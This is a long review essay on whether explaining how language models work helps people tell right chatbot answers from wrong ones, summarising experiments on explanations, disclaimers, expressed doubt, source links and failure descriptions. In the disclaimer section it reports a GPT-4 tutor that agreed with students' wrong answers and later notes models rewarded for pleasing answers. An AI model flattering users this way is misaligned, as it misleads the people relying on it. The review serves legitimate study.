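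Researchers could easily adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure by asking people who have just heard the next-word explanation to explain, step by step, why a chatbot gets one sum right and a similar one wrong. Most people would probably then rate their understanding lower. But the procedure measures how people rate themselves, so researchers would need another test to find out whether they also check more answers or reject more wrong ones.

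Two studies suggest a similar illusion with AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and others in which people felt they understood an AI system after it had explained its decisions, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports an experiment with a system that answers questions about images and gives reasons in ordinary language. The reasons should have helped people work out what the system couldn't do, but participants had trouble forming an accurate picture of it even in a simple case. In both studies, the system explained particular answers. A simplified explanation of the whole system gives people less information for predicting a particular case, so it seems unlikely to work better.

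### Irrelevant detail

People can also like an explanation for reasons unrelated to how much it explains. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added an irrelevant statement about the brain to some of them. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying with the statement, and the effect was largest for bad explanations. In 2016, Emily Hopkins and colleagues reported a similar preference in other sciences. People preferred explanations that referred to a more basic science, such as a biological explanation that mentioned chemistry, even when the reference was irrelevant.

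Mentioning tokens, weights and probabilities could give explanations of language models the same appeal. A model produces both correct and invented references by predicting tokens, so "it only predicts tokens" fits right and wrong answers equally well. Yet "it invented that reference because it only predicts tokens" sounds more informative than "it invented that reference".

Weisberg's and Hopkins's teams measured how good explanations seemed to people, not what people did after hearing them. The machine video had the most reductive detail, but it was not the only video that made Chen and colleagues' viewers more confident, so reductive detail is unlikely to be the whole reason for the effect.

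### Empty explanations

An explanation may persuade people even if it has no content. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and others, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine, 93% agreed.

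Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group saw real explanations, which described how the app used her age, weight and height to calculate her needs and showed the level of certainty for a recommendation.

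| Number of people (of 10 in each group) who... | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People who had learned nothing about the algorithm were as likely to feel they understood it as people who had learned something. The groups were very small, though, and everyone in them had a background in IT. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised that the mother would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her. They may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason. Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake either, because the mother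 had agreed to eat it if avoiding it would affect her results too much.

Other experiments found the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to stick with their own intuition. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Empty explanations therefore seem to raise trust only if people don't notice a problem with them, and perhaps only if people have no strong view of their own.

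An unhelpful simplified explanation of a language model could be harder to spot than a bogus reason for a particular answer. "It learned from huge amounts of text" is true and makes sense, so nobody has cause to object, but it barely helps a user decide whether to accept an answer. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. An experiment on next-word prediction could do this by giving a third group an equally long text about language models that contains nothing relevant to the models' errors. If that text raised confidence just as much, the content of the next-word explanation would not be the cause of the increase.

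### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

An explanation with useful content can still hinder judgement. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a statistical model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw how the model calculated its predictions. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

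As the researchers expected, people who saw the workings of the simplest model were best at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the most complex black-box model were, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow the model any more closely when making their own estimates. Doing so would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment, so the first result may have been due to chance.

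The more troubling result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 above a one-bathroom apartment of the same size, although few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home. In three of the four experiments, people who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Before giving their final estimate, people... | Effect of seeing the workings on correcting the mistake |
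|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed the model's prediction, then saw it | Harmful |
| 2 (prices cut to a tenth) | Guessed the model's prediction, then saw it | Harmful |
| 3 | Priced every apartment themselves, then met the model | None detected |
| 4, no warning | Saw the model's prediction | Harmful |
| 4, with a warning | Saw the prediction and a note that the apartment was unusual | None detected |

The harm in the first two experiments had two plausible causes. The details of the model could have distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, or people who could see the workings may have guessed the model's high price accurately and then stayed close to their own guess. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing stage, and the harm remained when people got no warning. A short warning removed it. Both results favour distraction.

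The participants had all the information they needed to catch the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the same figure, $350,000 per bathroom, to design an apartment that the model would misprice. Knowing how the model worked helped the researchers find a weakness, but it didn't help participants notice the mistake while they were pricing the apartment.

This experiment applies less to language models than to simple formulas. Nobody can show a user a language model's billions of weights, and a single sentence about next-word prediction is unlikely to overload anyone. A chatbot that displays pages of reasoning is closer to what the experiment tested, because a reader absorbed in the steps might overlook something odd in the question.

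In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and Hoey (2026) object to "looking inside" a language model for a different reason. They argue that researchers describe a model's insides using concepts brought from outside, which people may mistake for the model's own. They also argue that many so-called explanations are misnamed and can increase over-reliance. They base their case on demonstrations and conceptual analysis. This objection doesn't apply to the apartment-price model, because the formula people saw was the model itself.

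### Knowledge of AI and confidence in one's own results

If explanations can create unwarranted confidence, people who know a lot about AI might be overconfident too. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) report evidence of this in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each. Participants then estimated how many they had solved and completed an AI literacy questionnaire, rating their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI.

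Participants with AI solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone solved 13.7, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5. Participants were 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones, so they were only a little better than chance at telling them apart (an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance).

People who rated their technical understanding highly tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire were not significantly related to overestimation, so the paper's summary that "higher AI literacy" went with less accurate self-assessment is too broad. Technical understanding was unrelated to how many problems people solved and to how well their confidence separated right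 answers from wrong ones.

Even the small correlation may have little to do with knowledge. Both measures are self-ratings, and someone who tends to think well of themselves will report both a high test score and a good understanding of AI. Participants also completed the questionnaire after the problems, so feeling they had done well with ChatGPT could have raised their ratings. Clerc and colleagues give another reason to distrust such questionnaires. Their workshop clearly changed how French pupils used a chatbot, but no single part of the pupils' self-ratings changed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

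It is also unclear whether AI made people overconfident. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Those with ChatGPT overestimated by 3.8 problems and those without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount. This fits the phrase "none the wiser", but it doesn't suggest that ChatGPT made people worse at judging their own scores.

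Overrating one's own performance doesn't always lead to over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compares the 63 most accurate participants in an experiment with the 63 least accurate. In the less accurate group, 46 people overestimated their performance, compared with 7 in the more accurate group. The less accurate group also relied on the AI too little, which contributed to their low scores. An explanation that makes people more confident in the model may lead them to accept more of its answers, while one that makes them more confident in themselves may lead them to accept fewer. A researcher who asks only how confident people feel could miss which kind of confidence has changed.

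### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. In each of the four groups asked, between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. The paper's studies of individuals measured literacy with knowledge tests instead of self-ratings.

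In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments on a five-point scale from not using it to submitting its work unchanged. Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower. In a comparison of 27 countries, people were also more favourable towards AI where fewer people had AI skills, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and life expectancy.

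Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it partly because it seems more magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. In their data, people with less knowledge did find AI more magical, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to use it. They were also more afraid of AI and thought it less capable, so a high opinion of its abilities can't explain that willingness.

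If the explanation is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer AI or a person to do various tasks. People with less knowledge were again more in favour of AI for tasks that seemed to require distinctly human qualities, but they were less in favour of it for the other tasks.

These results suggest that explaining next-word prediction might make chatbots less attractive, and Tully and colleagues warn companies that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal. But they measured what people already knew rather than teaching them. Their tests also covered much besides how AI produces its output, such as good practice and regulation. Wanting to use AI less is also different from using it well, since a student who avoids a chatbot altogether misses its right answers along with its wrong ones.

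Tully and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Fernandes and colleagues, even though knowledge goes with caution in one case and overconfidence in the other. Fernandes and colleagues made everyone use ChatGPT on every problem, so nobody could show reluctance by not using it, and then asked how well they had done. Tully and colleagues mostly asked whether people wanted to use AI. An engineer could refuse to let a chatbot write a wedding speech and still be too sure of the answers after using it for logic problems. Tully and colleagues also give logic as an example of an ability that people don't regard as distinctly human, so on their account people with more knowledge should be more willing to use AI for it. The "literate" people in the two sets of studies may also be quite different, because one team used self-ratings and the other mostly used tests.

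### When knowing the mechanism helps

Accurate knowledge of a mechanism can still help people predict what will happen in new cases, which is one of the main reasons for wanting it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the simplest model's workings were the best at predicting the prices it would give for apartments they hadn't seen before.

Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, studied how explanations affect the way people generalize. They told participants about invented plants, animals and objects. One was the "narp", a plant with a speckled pattern. All participants learned that a gene called XP2 causes the speckles and that the speckles attract butterflies, which help with pollination. In the second experiment, with 484 people, the researchers then emphasized either the mechanism (the gene) or the function (attracting butterflies). Participants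 read about other speckled plants, some with the same gene and some with the same function, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely these were to share further details of the narp's pattern, such as its high contrast.

Emphasizing the function made people expect more similarity between things with the same function (6.07, compared with 5.69 after the mechanistic explanation). Emphasizing the mechanism barely changed how much similarity they expected between things with the same mechanism (5.67 compared with 5.57), though a later part of the experiment showed signs of a small effect. In *When and how children use explanations to guide generalizations* (2022), 108 children aged four to seven were also more likely to generalize a property when the explanation they heard matched the basis for generalizing.

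So explanations influence what people expect in new cases, but these experiments can't show that the expectations become more accurate, because narps are invented and nobody can check whether their relatives have high-contrast speckles. Mechanistic explanations also had less influence than functional ones. Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest that people may not have understood the invented genes and compounds as well as they understood the functions. People could have the same difficulty with tokens and weights.

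Knowing how a language model works helps people catch its errors only if it helps them predict when the model will be wrong, which is harder than predicting what it will produce. Someone who knows that a pricing model adds $350,000 for each bathroom can predict its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but to see that the price is too high, they also have to know that the third bathroom isn't worth that much. Similarly, knowing that a language model picks likely words is enough to predict that its prose will be fluent, but to predict an error, a person also has to know that the correct words are sometimes unlikely ones, as with the page numbers of an obscure article.

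The user must also be able to recognize such a case from the request or the answer while thinking about something else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants could see how the model worked, but they still needed a warning beside the unusual apartment. A lesson heard last month is even easier to overlook. Answers must also be wrong more often in the cases the lesson warns about than in other cases. The Estonian students' lesson didn't meet this condition because its warning applied to every puzzle they saw.

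Lombrozo and Gwynne's results suggest that explaining what developers trained a model to do, as well as how it produces text, may also help. McCoy and colleagues reasoned this way about training on internet text, and users could do the same with the later stages of training. A user who knows that developers also rewarded the model for answers people liked has a reason to be suspicious of its agreement, and can ask again without revealing their opinion.

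## What helps users tell right answers from wrong ones?

Next-word prediction produces right and wrong answers alike, so users need some other cue to tell them apart, one that comes with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a cue:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

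The left side is the odds that an answer is wrong once the user has noticed the cue. A fact that is true of every answer leaves the odds unchanged, because the first fraction on the right equals 1. A cue that is five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones multiplies the odds by five. Researchers have tried several possible cues, including links to sources, expressions of doubt and descriptions of where a system fails.

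### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared two additions to a chatbot's answer, a paragraph of supporting details and three links to web pages. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from Theta, the fictitious model that Chen and colleagues later used. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses were a single sentence, while others added the details, the links, or both. The details supported only the answer Theta gave and didn't describe how Theta worked. The d-prime column is calculated from the other two columns.

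| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values, like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment, arise because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Without links, people could hardly tell a good argument from a bad one. They rated how well the explanations justified the answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

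Whether explanations did harm depends on the model's accuracy. With half the answers wrong, people who saw only links would get about 53 questions in 100 right, and people who saw only explanations about 48. If the model were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get 65 right with only links, 66 with only explanations, 58 with neither and 68 or 69 with both. An explanation that makes people more willing to agree is useful when the model is usually right, even though it increases over-reliance. At 80% accuracy, though, people would do better still by accepting every answer.

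Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click and about 20% for people who had no links. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the pages may not explain the whole difference. The links in the study led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do. Some participants wrote that having links at all made an answer more credible, and those people would be easy to mislead with bad links.

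Theta's responses also contained an unplanned cue, self-contradiction. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none for right answers did. One response stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83% of the consistent wrong ones.

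Noticing a contradiction helped in Kim and colleagues' study, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because only wrong answers contained contradictions. But the comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues also produced the wrong responses by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, which may lead to more contradictions than ordinary mistakes do.

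### Evidence one click away

People read more of the evidence when it is on the same page as the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim.

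Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which gives a d-prime of about 1. This can't be compared directly with the results for Theta, because choosing "more research" is easier than committing to the opposite answer. All participants had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their success came from it.

The researchers gave one group reasons for the AI's verdict, another group reasons for its uncertainty, and a third group only the verdict and percentage. The three groups relied on right verdicts at similar rates, and the same was true of wrong verdicts. People without a written explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups), so the explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the documents without detectably changing reliance.

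Evidence can mislead readers too. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. Statistics can make a text more convincing whether or not it is accurate, just as length can for a chatbot's answer.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes this experiment. The thesis covers explanations of individual answers, not general accounts of language models. It distinguishes between explanations that reflect the model's actual computation, explanations that people find plausible, and explanations that help people decide. Theta's explanations of wrong answers were plausible but didn't help people decide.

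### Expressing doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt about an answer. In an earlier paper, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw responses from a fictitious search engine that was wrong half the time. Half of the responses began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one of these groups, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems" for another. Participants could use any other resources, including the web.

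People who saw first-person expressions of doubt agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no expressions of doubt (74.8% against 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. The next table gives the researchers' exploratory breakdown, converted from accuracy to acceptance. For people without the AI, "accepted" means they gave the answer the AI would have given.

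| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 1.15 |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

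The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group accepted fewer of the answers that expressed doubt, but they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones whether or not an answer expressed doubt. Yet this group did better than people who never saw the phrases, even on answers that expressed no doubt.

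A likely reason is that the phrases prompted people to look things up. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of other answers. Searching gave them information that the phrases lacked. People without the AI searched for 93% of questions and had the highest accuracy of any group (74.2%). They also took less time than people whose AI never expressed doubt. So the first-person phrases seem to have brought back some of the searching that the AI's answers had replaced.

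Expressing doubt at random would help users less if the model were more accurate. Within the first-person group, the phrase reduced acceptance of right answers by 3 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 8. If a model is right 80% of the time, adding the phrase to 100 answers would lead users to accept about 2.4 fewer right answers and about 1.7 fewer wrong ones. The phrase would be more useful if it appeared mainly on doubtful answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

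Developers may be reluctant to use the more effective first-person phrases. People who saw them were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5) than people who saw impersonal phrases (3.36) or none (3.25). They were also more likely than the impersonal group to attribute the doubt to the AI's limitations (21% against 7%), while the impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information. The wording may have changed people's view of the AI as well as of the answer.

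### Disclaimers and hidden instructions

Many chatbots display the same warning whether or not an answer is doubtful. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested such a warning in a Canadian university course on databases in spring 2024. The 199 students first answered a difficult question alone, choosing any number of five options, and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor running on GPT-4. For about half the students, each of the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check its accuracy.

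On this question, the tutor tended to agree with students who asked whether an option was right, even when it wasn't. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used the tutor, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 with the disclaimer and by 0.14 without it.

The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), so the paper's claim that disclaimers improved performance is too firm. Students who saw the disclaimer also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, but this difference was even less certain. More importantly, the tutor was so unreliable that the experiment couldn't measure whether the disclaimer would also make students ignore good advice. Students who saw the disclaimer did write longer messages (26 words on average, against 22), which may mean that they questioned the tutor more carefully.

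Bo and colleagues also gave some students a general explanation of the tutor before they used it. One group read its full system prompt, the instructions that developers give a model and usually hide from users. A second read a summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, and a third read an unrelated text. The first two groups learned about the tutor from what Dennett calls the design stance. They were told that it was meant to guide students without giving direct solutions, but not which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

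Neither disclosure detectably reduced the harm to students' scores. But students who had read the system prompt gained less confidence in their answers than students who had read the unrelated text, so they were somewhat better calibrated. They were also more likely to put the question in their own words instead of copying it into the chat.

At first, both disclosures made the tutor seem more helpful. After using it, students who had read either one lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 for those who had read neither. Knowing what the developers wanted the tutor to do may have led students to expect it to do that well.

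### Ten answers to the same question

Another way to explain next-word prediction is to show people that it involves chance. Because software usually picks each token partly at random, a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people at a university three displays of GPT-4 answers: one answer to a question, ten answers at once, and ten answers with similar passages marked in colour. They hoped that seeing the variation would help people trust the model appropriately and think of it less as a person.

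Participants' ratings of trust and human-likeness did not differ significantly between the displays, though a study of 19 people could have detected only large effects. The interviews are more informative. One question was which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. The model's answers varied, and one participant sensibly concluded that it "has no idea what it's talking about".

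When the model's answers to a question about the densities of Jupiter and Saturn agreed with each other, one participant trusted it because it "might be drawing from a reliable source or database." Another said they wouldn't even check Google. Showing multiple answers was meant to demonstrate the role of chance, which should have weakened the belief that the model looks up its answers. Instead, it led the first participant to that belief, even though most of the participants were studying computer science.

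Repetition shows only that the model strongly favours an answer. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all produce it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The ten answers also come from the same model with the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate sources. Swoopes and colleagues print ten answers to the puzzle, and eight of them name Keira, though two of those eight go on to argue for Clarissa. A reader who trusted the majority would have got the puzzle wrong, because Keira is the oldest in her family and so can't have an elder brother.

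Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence was higher on average for right answers, so an answer that a model repeats is somewhat more likely to be right. Disagreement between its answers is stronger evidence of a mistake, because incompatible answers can't both be right. But some participants didn't see disagreement as a sign of error. One thought that varied answers showed wide knowledge of the subject, and another thought they made the model seem more human, since people also give different answers when asked repeatedly.

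Repetition may have a similar effect in ordinary chats. Before their main experiment with Theta, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong". People kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and some said it had risen because ChatGPT gave the same answer again.

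### Describing where a system fails

It can help to tell people that an AI often confuses two kinds of woodpecker, even if they don't know why it does. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. They tested them with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw a note whenever the item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. A note might say that the AI was right on 20% of items of that type, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

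The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could control its errors. Each person saw 30 items, and the AI was wrong on eight. In the group that received notes, ten items had one, and seven of the eight errors were among these ten. The odds that the AI was wrong were therefore 8 to 22 across all items, but 7 to 3 for items with a note. Someone who rejected every answer with a note and accepted the rest would have accepted 19 of the 22 right answers and only one of the eight wrong ones. That gives a d-prime of about 2.2, which a general increase in suspicion could not achieve.

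Actual participants gained much less. People with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds, but no more accurate on the satellite images, which people could already label well. On all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who had the AI without the notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

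The notes helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer often followed its mistakes, while people who also saw the note corrected many of them. On the reviews, the notes didn't detectably improve accuracy where they appeared. The AI was wrong on seven of the ten reviews with notes, and since a review is either real or fake, participants could have got those seven right by reversing its verdict every time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Unlike looking again at a picture of a bird, rereading a review helps little if the person can't recognize a fake.

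The researchers also report that people relied more on the AI for items without notes, where it was right 95% of the time. But the difference from people who saw no notes at all was not significant on the bird task, and the paper reports no significant difference on the other two tasks. People's ratings of trust didn't change either. A real increase in reliance would be an important benefit, because warning people about some answers would also reassure them about the rest.

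### Examples with feedback

Notes beside each answer require software that recognizes risky cases, but people can instead be taught to recognize them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that compares people's past decisions with an AI's answers and finds types of case where people should have relied on the AI more or less. A language model then writes a sentence describing each type of case, such as uncongested highways at night.

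Each lesson began with an example. The learner answered it with the AI's help, then found out whether they and the AI had been right. The software then described the type of case, showed more examples and recommended using or ignoring the AI on such cases. At the end, learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong. In an earlier study by the team, people had to work out the types of case for themselves, and only half described them accurately. Those who did performed better afterwards. In He and colleagues' experiment, practice alone did not help people judge hotel reviews, perhaps because nobody told them what the classifier's mistakes had in common.

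The new lessons helped with one of two tasks. In the first task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

| | Traffic lights | Questions with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
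| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, recommendations beside answers instead of lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised people's accuracy by about five points, making them more accurate with the AI than either they or the AI were alone. They also used the AI's answer more often (in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.5%). The paper doesn't report how often they accepted right and wrong answers separately, so the gain could have come from accepting more right answers, rejecting more wrong ones, or both. People who took a simpler course, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, were 80.4% accurate, which is too close to the other results to show whether the descriptions mattered.

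GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than the participants, so they had less reason to overrule it. Mozannar and colleagues also noticed that its explanations often revealed its difficulties, such as a question that didn't specify which president it was about. People could use that cue without lessons. Recommendations beside the answers seem to have lowered performance, though the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

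Everyone who worked with the AI first read a card about it, including those who got no lessons. For the traffic-light images, the card gave the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. The AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. The card's template also has a space for the model's training objective and lists next-word prediction as an example. Since no one used the AI without reading the card, the results can be used to measure the effect of adding lessons but not the effect of the card alone.

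### When the model changes

Descriptions of failures are useful because they are specific, but being specific also makes them go out of date. If an update made the bird classifier 95% accurate on every species, the old description would cause under-reliance. Users who still rejected its answers on woodpeckers and the other species with notes would be rejecting right answers about 95% of the time, and they could not notice this without feedback. This matters more for chatbots, because their developers often replace the underlying model and may add a search tool without changing the product's name. The finding that Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date about three times as often as ChatGPT's was useful to American voters in the autumn of 2026, but it may not hold for the next version of either.

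Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers repeat their tests after each update and give users new descriptions. They point out that an update can fix one fault and create another, so users with an accurate picture of the old model may make new mistakes. Repeating the tests is easier for a classifier that identifies ten kinds of bird than for a chatbot that people can ask about any subject. Someone has to choose which subjects to test, and users have to remember the results or see them when they need them.

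A general explanation needs fewer updates. "It may invent an exact detail that it hasn't learned well" applies to many models and to subjects nobody has tested. But it is much less precise because it gives no error rates, and it can become less useful as models change. For example, the gap in performance between common and rare tasks shrank greatly from GPT-4 to o1.

Users can check an answer against outside evidence without knowing which model produced it or how. For example, a voter can compare a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline with the date on the election office's website.
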